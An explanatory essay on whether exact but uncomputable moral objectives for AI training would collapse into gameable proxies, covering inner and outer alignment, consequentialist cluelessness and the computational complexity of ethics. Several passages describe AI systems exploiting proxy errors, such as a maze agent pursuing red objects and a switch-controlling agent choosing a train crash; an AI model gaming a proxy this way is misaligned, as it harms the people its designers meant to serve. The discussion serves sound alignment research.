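# Moral objectives that cannot be computed exactly, and whether approximating them brings back gameable proxies

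## The argument and the ideas it uses

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. This is difficult partly because those goals are hard to state. Designers have no formula for acting well, so they train a system on a measurable proxy, such as the ratings people give its answers, and the proxy sometimes differs from what they care about. Some researchers hope that mathematics could remove this part of the problem. If someone wrote morality down as an exact function that gives every act or outcome a definite value, designers would no longer have to train on a proxy.

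A *moral criterion* is a rule that states what makes an act right or an outcome good, whether or not anyone can apply it. A *formal objective* is a moral criterion written as a mathematical function, which has a definite value even if nobody can compute it. Leake and Persson attempt to work out something close to a formal objective in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. Their scheme, QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), relies on *counterfactuals*, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. The counterfactual in QACI is roughly what a person would have answered if they had received a different question. The scheme is meant to specify human values without listing any.

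*The formal goal is a pointer*, a short defence of such plans, reports that people often respond to them with "That's not computable". This becomes a serious objection when a system has to be trained. Designers who cannot compute the exact function must train on an approximation. That approximation is again a proxy, and a system that optimises it hard enough will exploit the places where it is wrong.

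### How training uses an objective

Engineers train a neural network by choosing an objective function and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm, rather than the engineers, searches for parameters that do well on the function (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*). In outline, the system produces an output, the function scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have raised the score, then repeats the cycle. For a language model, the scoring function is often trained too. People compare the model's responses, and a *reward model* learns from their comparisons to score new ones. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of feedback as a partial encoding of human values.

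Each training step requires a value from the objective function, so if an exact function took a billion years to return its first value, the parameters would stay unchanged for all that time.

Hubinger and colleagues split the problem of getting the right behaviour out of this process into two parts. *Outer alignment* means that the training objective matches what the designers want. *Inner alignment* means that the goal the trained system pursues matches the training objective. In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may head for either, since both habits earned full reward in training. An agent that heads for the red objects has failed at inner alignment, even though the objective is correct.

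Hubinger and colleagues used "inner alignment" only for trained systems that run their own internal search for outputs that score well. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any case where the designers specified the goal perfectly but the model implements some other function. Under either usage, an exact moral objective solves at most outer alignment. Researchers dispute whether the two problems separate this cleanly. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* discusses the views of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who mostly reserves the terms for a particular two-step plan that starts by developing an objective.

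### Consequences and expected value

Consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences, is the moral criterion easiest to write as a function. In the classic version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative open to the agent. Whether an act is right then depends on how numbers compare, at least if the good of different people can be measured on one scale, which philosophers dispute.

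Consequentialists also disagree about whether to judge acts by their expected value or their actual value. The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an aid agency can run a risky programme, with a 90 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10 per cent chance of doing 500 units of harm, or a safe one that does 60 units of good for certain. The risky programme's expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so the safe programme is better by this measure. Someone who judges by what actually happens will find, nine times in ten, that the risky programme would have been the right one, though nobody could have known it beforehand. PhilPapers' *varieties of consequentialism* calls the view that ranks outcomes by actual value objective consequentialism, and its rival subjective consequentialism. The choice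 between them matters to any claim about what nobody can compute, because expected value depends on probabilities that an agent might have, whereas actual value depends on facts the agent may never learn.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, write one such objective out in full. The value of a sequence of acts α, begun in a world ω, is

M(α, ω) = U(s₀) + γU(s₁) + γ²U(s₂) + …

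Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the successive states of every entity that matters morally, U is the welfare in a state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The sum has infinitely many terms, and Kanwal and colleagues assume that real agents cannot evaluate it exactly. These agents instead use an *approximation*, a computable function or procedure that replaces the formal objective. They stop the sum after a fixed number of steps, and they sort individuals into groups and treat everyone in a group the same way.

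An agent that stops adding up future welfare too early can choose a much worse act. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and one act yields 10 units of welfare at once and nothing afterwards, while another yields 2 units at every step for ever. Their exact values are 10 and 20. An agent that adds up only the first four steps values the second act at about 6.9 and chooses the first. Its *regret*, the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the option it chose, is 10. The discount factor keeps the sum finite, but it also gives less moral weight to later welfare. At 0.9 a step, welfare a hundred steps away counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of welfare now, which a consequentialist who gives equal weight to people whenever they live would not accept.

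### Evaluation, optimisation and tractability

*Evaluation* computes the value of one given option. *Optimisation* finds the option with the highest value, and it can be infeasible even when evaluation is instant. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that can carry out any combination of 30 optional actions. If the actions did not affect one another, the agent could evaluate each one once and perform those with positive value. But actions do interact. For example, two medicines that each help a patient may do harm together. The agent therefore has to consider whole combinations. There are 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 non-empty combinations of 30 actions, and checking them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

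A faster machine helps less than one might expect. At a billion combinations a second, 30 actions take about a second, 50 take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years, because every further action doubles the work. (Stenseke prints 37 billion years for the last case, which is the figure at one combination a second.)

Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³ but not 2ⁿ. A problem can be tractable even if exhaustive search is slow, because there may be a faster method when the values of combinations follow a pattern. To prove a problem intractable, one has to show that no method runs in polynomial time.

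Complexity theory sorts problems with yes-or-no answers into classes by the resources they need. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those in which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find. "Is some combination of these actions worth at least 100?" is in NP if evaluation is quick, because any such combination proves the "yes". co-NP contains the problems in which a "no" has a short proof of this kind. For example, a single harmful combination disproves the claim that all of them are harmless. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Deciding whether a player has a winning strategy in a game of limited length is typically in PSPACE, because the strategy has to work against every reply. A problem is *undecidable*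 if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, even with unlimited time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that whether an arbitrary program ever halts is undecidable.

P lies inside NP, and NP inside PSPACE, but nobody has proved that either NP or PSPACE contains problems outside P, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. Many claims that a moral problem is intractable rest on showing that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. These claims therefore depend on the conjecture that P and NP differ, which most computer scientists believe. The classes also describe the worst case, the hardest input of each size, which may be very different from the inputs an agent meets.

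### The argument in five lines

1. Nobody can compute the formal objective exactly.
2. Training needs a computable score.
3. So designers train on an approximation of the formal objective.
4. Strong optimisation finds and exploits an approximation's errors.
5. So the exactness of the objective disappears in practice.

Lines 3 and 5 are conclusions. A critic has to reject one of the other lines or find a gap in the reasoning.

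Premise 1 covers several obstacles. An agent may lack the facts that the function takes as input, and the usual example is facts about the far future. It may have the facts but too little time to process them. The problem may also be undecidable, in which case more time would not help. Stenseke surveys problems from consequentialism, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) and virtue ethics, finds most of them intractable and some undecidable, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

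Some related theorems do not support premise 1, although they appear to. Melo and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs will always meet a given standard, but they assume a standard that a computer can apply. Nayebi, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, proves that when there are enough agents or candidate objectives, no amount of computing power removes the overhead of bringing the agents to approximate agreement. This overhead comes from communication, and it arises even if each objective is easy to compute.

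Those who deny premise 1 can say that the right objective is an expected value relative to the agent's evidence, so the agent can calculate it without the missing facts. They can also say that the objective can be computed in the cases that matter, even if it is hard to compute in the worst case.

Premise 2 depends on the word "computable". According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical function as its objective, and human preferences are too vague and context-dependent for anyone to supply one in full. An exact moral objective would meet the requirement of being explicit. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, sets a stricter requirement, that a loss or reward "has to be measurable and computable". The argument needs the stricter requirement because a function can be explicit and still be far beyond what any computer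 can calculate.

*The formal goal is a pointer* denies this. On this view, the objective only has to pick out the right values, and a sufficiently capable system would find a cleverer way to work out what they are than running the definition. Moral philosophy has an older, similar reply. When critics object that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act, most consequentialists answer that they are offering a criterion of rightness, not a *decision procedure*, the steps an agent follows to choose an act. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a procedure in which rules dominate. It is an open question whether the reply carries over from a person choosing an act to a system in training, which still needs a score.

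The step to line 3 assumes that any score that is feasible to compute must sometimes differ from the exact objective. Proposals for training through structured argument challenge this assumption. Two systems argue over a verdict, and a judge with limited resources checks only the point in dispute. Proponents hope that the reward for winning will favour the answer that the full calculation would give.

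Premise 4 concerns a system that optimises a *proxy*, a quantity used in place of the one that matters. *Gaming* a proxy means raising its score in ways that leave the value it stands for unchanged or lower it. Cross and colleagues give a deliberately small example in which an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach. People value the four possible settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns), and 0 (both turn, and crash). The agent assigns the same values, except that it gives the crash 1.0. Its values are correct for three of the four settings, but if it chooses the setting it values most, it chooses the crash every time, whereas setting the switches at random would average 0.5 on people's values.

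So near-agreement does not guarantee a good outcome, though the example does not show how often real approximations make such damaging errors. Critics of premise 4 may ask for a *worst-case guarantee*, a bound on error that holds for every input. A tight bound would rule out the mistake about the crash. An *average-case guarantee*, which holds only on average over a stated distribution of inputs, might still allow it. Other critics accept the errors and weaken the optimiser instead. For example, a quantilizer selects from some top fraction of the options instead of always choosing the best one.

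Line 5 has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, an approximation to an exact objective is no better than the proxies designers already use. On the weak reading, designers merely get less than they hoped for. A defender of formal objectives can accept the weak reading and dispute the strong one. An exact function defines what counts as an error, so designers could compare the regret of rival approximations, at least in cases small enough to calculate in full. An exact function might also make it easier to get a trained system to pursue the right goal, but that is a claim about inner alignment and needs a separate argument.

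## What cannot be known about long-run consequences

Premise 1, that nobody can compute the formal objective exactly, rests partly on ignorance of the far future. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" that people can foresee hardly any of the consequences of their acts. Philosophers now use *cluelessness* to mean having no adequate basis for judging which of two acts has the better consequences overall.

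### Lenman's argument

The part of the argument that bears on computing an objective runs as follows in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout from a 2009 ethics course:

1. Acts that affect who is later born usually have vast effects that nobody can trace. So do acts that lead to such acts.
2. Many of the most morally significant acts affect who is later born, and a very large number of trivial acts lead to ones that do.
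3. So the foreseeable consequences of all these acts are a tiny part of their actual consequences.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether their most significant acts are right.

Lenman then argues that Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust also changed who was later born, so a consequentialist could hardly tell whether it was wrong. Since it plainly was wrong, he concludes that consequentialism is false. The objection to formal objectives depends only on the claim that nobody can tell which act has the best actual consequences, and a consequentialist can accept that claim and keep the theory.

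*The cluelessness objection* (Chappell, 2023) adapts an example of Lenman's. Many centuries ago, a doctor saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. The foreseeable good is enormous by ordinary standards, but the unforeseeable harm is far greater. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that Hitler's birth may not have been necessary for the Holocaust. The rescue would still have changed who was born in later generations.

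Much smaller acts have similar effects. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines helping an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both people's journeys, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A difference of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is partly an effect of helping the old lady.

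Greaves rejects two reasons for ignoring these effects. G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that effects fade with time, but the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows from one generation to the next. Others suggest that the good and bad effects cancel out. Some of them will, but the total still tends to drift away from zero, as in a random walk. Suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of one unit and a million independent later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit. The size of the later total grows with the square root of the number of effects and averages about 800 units in one direction or the other, so the act has roughly a 50.04 per cent chance of turning out better than doing nothing. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better actual consequences than another.

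### Effects that cancel in expectation

A consequentialist can reply that people should judge acts by their expected value. In the example, the million later effects have an expected value of zero because each is as likely to be good as bad, so the act's expected value is the one unit that anybody can foresee.

Greaves applies the same reasoning to particular effects. Helping the old lady might lead to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her might too, by an equally plausible chain of events. Let p be the probability that only helping would produce the dictator, and q the probability that only walking past would. If the dictator would do D units of harm, these possibilities change the expected advantage of helping by (q − p)D. When p and q are equal, the change is zero, however large D is.

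To set p equal to q, the agent needs a *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman objects that this principle is false, and in its general form it contradicts itself. Greaves gives the example of the colour of a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. The probability of red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/5 if they are red, green, blue, yellow and some other colour.

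Greaves replies that only the unrestricted principle is false. People rightly give heads a probability of 1/2 when they know nothing about a coin. Medical statistics also relies on some form of indifference, since analysts usually start from a "flat" assumption about how well a treatment works. The stories about the dictator come in exactly matching pairs, so equal probabilities seem clearly right there. She concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the restricted principle in general. A person who can recognise the clear cases may not need a general statement, but designers who write expected value into a formal objective would, because the probabilities are part of the function.

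Friederich (2025) argues in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that exact equality is also too much to ask for. Someone who helps the old lady is more likely to be her friend five years later, to have met her children or to have fallen in love with her son. Friederich proposes a weaker condition, that the agent has no reason to think the unforeseeable consequences of either act would systematically tend to be substantially better. This condition fits the example, but the contribution of those consequences is no longer exactly zero.

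Chappell tries to do without an indifference principle. He holds that saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, and that unknown effects give no reason to revise that figure until a sceptic shows that another is better. This seems sensible for a person deciding whether to save a child. But a system that computes a score without the unknown effects treats their expected contribution as zero, and that choice needs a justification. Chappell has a stronger answer to another of Lenman's complaints, that the foreseeable good gives only a very weak reason to act because it is so small beside everything else at stake. Chappell points out that a saved life is worth just as much when larger things are also at stake.

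A different reply relies on statistics. Joanna Burch-Brown argued in 2014 that people have good evidence that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though they cannot trace the consequences of a single act. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, compares this knowledge to a board on which balls fall through rows of pegs. Nobody can predict the path of one ball, but moving the release point to the left moves the whole pile at the bottom to the left. He thinks people can similarly be almost certain that donating to Oxfam has a higher expected value than a killing spree, without knowing either value. The reply is convincing for contrasts like that one, but it is harder to apply to two well-meant policies whose effects over a thousand years might point in opposite directions, since nobody has observed a sample of such effects.

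### Reasons that nobody can weigh

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's *simple cluelessness*. The evidence about the acts' unforeseeable effects is symmetrical, so those effects don't change the comparison. In *complex cluelessness*, an agent has some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

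Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. She supposes that $3,000 saves the life of one child under five, which adds 60 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health) at about $50 each. But saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, which could be good or bad. It may also reduce people's political involvement and affect how wealthy societies become, and through that the risk of human extinction. Greaves thinks these effects almost certainly amount to a net gain or loss of more than 60 life years, but nobody knows which.

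The principle of indifference doesn't help here. The arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, and no plausible principle requires someone to give two claims equal probability just because the debate between them is unresolved.

Greaves explores the idea that a rational donor in this position has *imprecise probabilities*. Her state of mind corresponds to a set of probability functions instead of a single one, and the set includes every function that the evidence supports equally well. Suppose, with invented figures, that the donor compares giving $3,000 with keeping it, and counts only the effects on other people. The knock-on effects of giving will be worth either 200 life years or −200, and p is the probability that they are positive. The expected difference between giving and keeping is then

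60 + 200p − 200(1 − p) = 400p − 140

The expected difference between giving and keeping is positive if p is above 0.35. If the evidence supports every p from 0.2 to 0.6 equally well, the expected difference runs from −60 to +100. Some reasonable probability functions then favour giving and others favour keeping, so the expected difference has no determinate sign. A narrower range might still give a determinate sign. If p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the difference runs from +20 to +100, and giving is better at every value in that range.

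The calculation has to use the difference in expected value between the acts, because separate ranges for each act can mislead. Two acts might both have expected values anywhere from about −1,000 to 1,000, even though one is better by 10 under every function in the set.

Greaves considers three rules for choosing with such a set. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every function, so the donor may either give or keep her money. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative has a higher expected value under any function, so the donor may do neither. A supervaluational rule gives a definite verdict only where all the functions agree, so it is indeterminate whether she may give. Greaves finds the supervaluational rule the most promising explanation of why such choices feel uncomfortable, whereas a donor who knew that giving and keeping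 were equally good could happily toss a coin. But none of the three rules gives the donation the value that a training process needs.

An orthodox Bayesian would say that a rational donor settles on a single p. Designers could do the same and write the number into the objective. With p at 0.5, giving is worth 60 life years more than keeping, and the function is exact again. Another team with the same evidence might choose 0.3, which makes giving worth 20 life years less than keeping. The two teams' systems would then act differently, and the evidence would not show that either team had made a mistake.

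It is unclear how serious the problem is. Greaves observes that choosing a career or going to war has the same structure, and that most people live with some arbitrariness in such decisions without feeling paralysed. But *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is more problematic than she believes. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, sketches a formal account without imprecise probabilities and argues that orthodox decision theory still cannot handle cluelessness.

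### How much research can settle

Friederich thinks that people can reduce complex cluelessness about near-term projects by studying them. He distinguishes *sensitive* causal links, which small changes in the circumstances would break, from *insensitive* ones, which would survive such changes. A light switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather, but helping the old lady leads to the birth of a particular child only because countless other events also happen.

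In Friederich's view, simple cluelessness usually involves sensitive links, while complex cluelessness usually involves insensitive ones. The exceptions look artificial, such as a traveller at a fork in the road who has no clue which branch leads to her boat, although the result depends on her choice in a stable way. Insensitive links operate in many circumstances, so researchers can look for them. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, examined whether the malaria nets breed resistance in mosquitoes, distort local markets, lead to unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these effects was likely to outweigh the benefits. Friederich also notes that child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen for decades without the collapse from overpopulation that some writers predicted.

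Evidence of this kind narrows the range of reasonable probabilities, perhaps enough to settle whether an action's expected effect is good or bad overall. But it covers only years or decades, while a sum over all future welfare extends indefinitely. Friederich accepts that projects aimed at the distant future remain hard to assess. Research on reflecting sunlight away from the earth might limit global warming, or it might weaken governments' efforts to cut emissions and leave the planet hotter. There is no past record of such projects, and even a small trial could weaken those efforts.

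He sets sensitive effects aside as ethically irrelevant because thousands of other events could equally be called "the" cause of the child's birth. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a related proposal, in which another person's voluntary act breaks the causal chain. It also gives a reason to doubt that proposal, which is that the case for famine relief doesn't seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine. Designers could adopt either restriction, but their objective would then no longer count all future welfare.

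### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The donor's calculation assumes that she can at least list what might happen. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) drops this assumption in its formal account of agents. There, an agent generally cannot compute the set of a plan's possible consequences, so it works with a set of expected consequences. Its expectations are correct if they include every real possibility. An agent could meet that standard by ruling nothing out, but its expectations would then not help it choose a plan.

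*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows that an act may have results she cannot describe. She gives each act a probability of surprise, which she revises as she sees outcomes, and gives all surprises a single value, v*. The value of an act a is then

ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · E(a)

where ξ(a) is the probability of surprise and E(a) is the expected value over the outcomes she can describe. Suppose a bold act has an expected value of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of surprise, while a cautious act has an expected value of 9 and a 2 per cent chance. If v* is 0, the bold act is better, by 9 to 8.82. If v* is −10, the cautious act is better, by 8.62 to 8. The order flips at a v* of −2.25. The model makes the choice computable, but the choice may depend on a guess about outcomes that the agent cannot even describe.

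### Whether there is a fact to know

Some philosophers accept that we are ignorant of long-run consequences but deny that this counts against consequentialism. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness is no worse for consequentialists than general scepticism is for metaphysical realists, who believe that the world is a certain way whatever anyone thinks about it. Chappell imagines someone who must pull a lever left or right, knowing that the fate of the world depends on the choice but not which direction will save it. The person's ignorance doesn't show that the fate of the world is morally unimportant. These replies defend the truth of a moral criterion but do not affect premise 1.

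In Chappell's example, one position of the lever really would save the world. Hájek doubts that ordinary choices are like this. Suppose someone helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. To call this the best act, an objective consequentialist has to compare the consequences of both acts. But the trip to the pub never happened, so it has no consequences, and the comparison has to use a counterfactual about what would have happened if the helper had gone.

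If the world is indeterministic, the first coin toss after her arrival at the pub might have landed heads or tails. Hájek thinks it is false that it would have landed heads, and also false that it would have landed tails. Every later conception also depends on chance, so there is no fact about who would have been born. Determinism doesn't solve the problem, because "if she had gone to the pub" doesn't specify exactly how she would have gone. Arriving 17 milliseconds past a given second might lead to a future full of saints, and arriving a millisecond later to one full of tyrants.

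A consequentialist could evaluate each exact arrival time separately, but she could not choose between them. Even if God told her which millisecond was best, she could not aim for it, a problem Hájek calls *clumsiness*. Her exact movements would not determine the future either, because under deterministic laws the future depends on the state of the whole world, and she is a very small part of it.

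Pruss (2008) points out that if an act is wrong only when some alternative would have had better consequences, and no such counterfactual is true, then every act is right.

Other philosophers think that for any condition, there is one complete way the world would have gone if that condition had held, and that basic facts about possibility make this so. If they are right, the problem is again that we don't know what would have happened. Hájek takes the view seriously but finds it incredible that reality contains endlessly many such facts.

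Hájek's own remedy is to replace the counterfactuals with probabilities. As PhilPapers' *Objective and subjective consequentialism* explains, an act in an indeterministic world may have only a probability distribution over outcomes. His example is a psychopath who could connect a doomsday device to a fair coin. Doing so would create a 1/2 chance that billions of people die, and an expected value includes that chance. The counterfactual "if he did it, billions would die" is false, because the coin might land the harmless way. Chances also barely depend on the exact millisecond when someone arrives, which largely removes the problem of clumsiness.

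An agent can use her own probabilities instead of objective chances, but if those probabilities are imprecise, they may not rank her options. Hájek thinks "indeterminacy" describes this better than "cluelessness", because there is no ranking for her to discover.

### Three obstacles to an exact value

An exact value may be impossible to obtain because there is no fact to compute, there is no evidence to compute it from, or the computation takes too long. More computing power helps only in the last case.

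If Hájek is right, an objective that depends on what would have happened has no definite value for most acts that nobody performs. A trained approximation will still score those acts, but the scores will be neither accurate nor inaccurate, because there are no true values to compare them with. Designers can repair the objective by using the chances of different outcomes, or by stipulating exactly how the imagined scenario begins. An objective that depends on counterfactual answers, as QACI does, needs some stipulation of this kind.

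When there is no evidence about long-run effects, whether designers can check a trained approximation depends on the objective. If the objective is actual value, each choice has a definite regret that nobody can measure, so designers could not tell a good approximation from a bad one by its long-run results. Expected value works better under simple cluelessness, because the unforeseeable effects contribute nothing to it, or too little to matter, and designers can check the approximation against the foreseeable effects.

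With complex cluelessness, there is no agreed target to measure error against. Suppose a trained system scores the malaria donation at +60 life years. That score is exactly right if p is 0.5, 120 too high if p is 0.2, and 40 too low if p is 0.6. The evidence supports all three values equally well. Designers can pick one and train the system towards it, but even if the system learns it perfectly, its scores will be accurate only relative to the value they chose.

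When the only obstacle is too little computing power, an approximation has a definite error, which designers can measure in small cases and, with faster machines, in larger ones. Some apparent cases of complex cluelessness may also be of this kind, if longer reasoning about existing evidence would show how to weigh it.

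## The cost of computing consequences and counterfactuals

Suppose an agent has every fact the formal objective takes as input: the starting state of the world, the laws by which one state leads to another, and the value of everything that might happen. It still has to compute a verdict, and Stenseke works out how much computation this takes in a series of increasingly realistic problems.

### Choosing acts with an oracle

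In the easiest problems, the agent has an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step. The agent proposes an action, and the oracle returns the action's moral value.

To choose one act out of n, the agent asks about each in turn and remembers the best so far, so the number of questions grows in proportion to n. If each act has three kinds of value, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, and the agent can add them up, choosing among ten acts takes 30 questions.

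An agent that may perform up to two acts also has to evaluate pairs of acts, because the value of a pair may differ from the sum of its parts. Order can matter too. For example, warning residents that their building will be demolished helps them escape only if the warning comes first. There are n² single acts and ordered pairs in total, so the problem is still tractable.

The number of options to evaluate grows quickly when the agent may combine any number of acts. Four acts give 15 possible sets. If order matters, they give 64 possible plans: 4 with one act, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four. Ten acts give 1,023 sets and 9,864,100 ordered plans. The number of ordered plans grows faster than the number of sets, roughly like the factorial n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 for n acts.

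These figures do not depend on the conjecture that P and NP differ. Stenseke lets the oracle's values follow any pattern or none, so an agent that skips even one plan may miss the best one. Real values usually have more structure. If acts affect one another only in pairs, then 465 numbers (one for each act and one for each pair) determine the value of every combination of 30 acts. The agent can evaluate any combination by adding up the numbers that apply, but finding the best one is still NP-hard in general.

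In all these problems, the agent can evaluate a single plan with one or a few questions. The amount of computation grows only because there are many plans to compare.

### Predicting outcomes without an oracle

A real agent has to predict outcomes itself. One common tool is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Stenseke draws one for a runaway trolley with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed, whether a trolley runs away and whether someone pulls the lever. The tables contain 22 probabilities, which are enough to determine the probability of each of the 256 possible combinations.

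To find out how likely the trolley is to head for a certain group of people on a public holiday, an agent can add up the probabilities of every combination of values in which both are true, then divide by the probability of a holiday. This means adding 64 numbers, or about a billion billion in a network with 62 variables.

Some networks allow shortcuts. In a chain, where each variable depends only on the one before, the agent can work one link at a time, so computing time grows only in proportion to the chain's length. But Stenseke cites Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means that no shortcut works for every network unless P equals NP. Inference is this hard because a network can encode a logical formula. Suppose 60 variables are fair coins and a final variable is true exactly when the coins satisfy some complicated formula. The final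 variable has a probability above zero only if the formula has a solution, so any method that computes the probability also determines whether a solution exists.

An agent may be unable to compute an exact score for even one option, let alone find the best one, because an act's expected value depends on probabilities of this kind.

Planning is harder still when an agent acts many times and its observations give only partial evidence about the true state of the world. Researchers model this as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. A solution is a policy that specifies what to do after every possible history of observations. With two possible observations at each step, a ten-step problem has 1,023 points where the agent might have to choose. If two acts are available at each point, the number of possible policies has 308 digits.

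According to Stenseke, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 2003 that the problem is undecidable over an infinite number of steps. If later rewards count for less, an agent can still get arbitrarily close to the best value by planning far enough ahead.

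In one of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten manager has fewer babysitters than children and wants to minimise mischief. The children keep acting whether or not anyone is watching them. Finding the best allocation in problems of this kind is PSPACE-hard even if every change is predictable, so chance is not the only source of difficulty.

### The trolley problem as a planning task

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) analyzes how hard it is to check whether a moral principle permits a given plan.

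A planning task in their model has variables with a limited number of values, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. An action's effects can depend on the state in which it happens. Some actions belong to the agent, others happen by themselves at set times, and nothing is random. A utility function assigns a number to each of the agent's actions and to each *fact*, which is a variable with a particular value. Bad actions and facts have negative utilities. The value of a state is the sum of the utilities of its facts.

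In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Lindner and colleagues model this with four variables: whether the man is alive, whether the five are alive, where the trolley is, and which way the lever points. At the start, everyone is alive and the lever points towards the five. The bystander's only action is to pull the lever. The trolley advances by itself at times 1 and 2, first onto the track that the lever selects and then into whoever is there. The goal is for the five to survive.

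The one man's survival has a utility of 1 and his death −1. The survival of the five has a utility of 5 and their deaths −5. Everything else, including pulling the lever, has a utility of 0. The final state has a utility of 5 − 1 = 4 if the bystander pulls the lever and 1 − 5 = −4 if she does nothing.

In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a bridge into its path. The final states are again worth 4 and −4, but the act of pushing itself has a utility of −1.

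The model's version of deontology permits a plan if none of its actions has a negative utility. Utilitarianism permits a plan if no reachable state is worth more than its final state. Do-no-harm permits a plan if every bad fact in the final state would remain no matter which of the plan's actions the agent had skipped. A stricter principle, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, also forbids harm through inaction. It permits a plan only if no other plan would have avoided any of the bad facts in its final state.

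Another principle, do-no-instrumental-harm, allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the goal. The principle of double effect also requires that no action is bad in itself, that the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and that the final state has a positive value.

| Principle | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man | Cost of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permitted | Forbidden | Polynomial |
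| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permitted | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | Permitted | Permitted | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | Forbidden | Forbidden | PSPACE-complete |

Deontology takes little computation here because the utility of each action is part of the input, so a checker only has to scan the plan for an action with negative utility. Under a different formalisation, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) found deontology and consequentialism equally complex, and *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius) notes that Reynolds's analysis gives exponential time for both. Deontology would also require more than a scan of the plan if the checker had to work out whether an action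 counts as, say, deception.

Checking whether a plan is permissible under utilitarianism is hard because the checker has to know whether the agent could have reached a better state. To prove how hard, Lindner and colleagues take an arbitrary planning problem and add two rewards worth 1 each. The agent can collect the first reward at once, but can collect the second only after solving the original problem. The plan "collect the first reward and stop" is permissible only if the original problem has no solution. So judging a one-action plan can be as hard as solving any planning problem in the model. There may not even be a short proof that the plan is impermissible, because the better plan may be extremely long. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs takes a few lines to describe, but its shortest solution has more than 18 billion billion moves.

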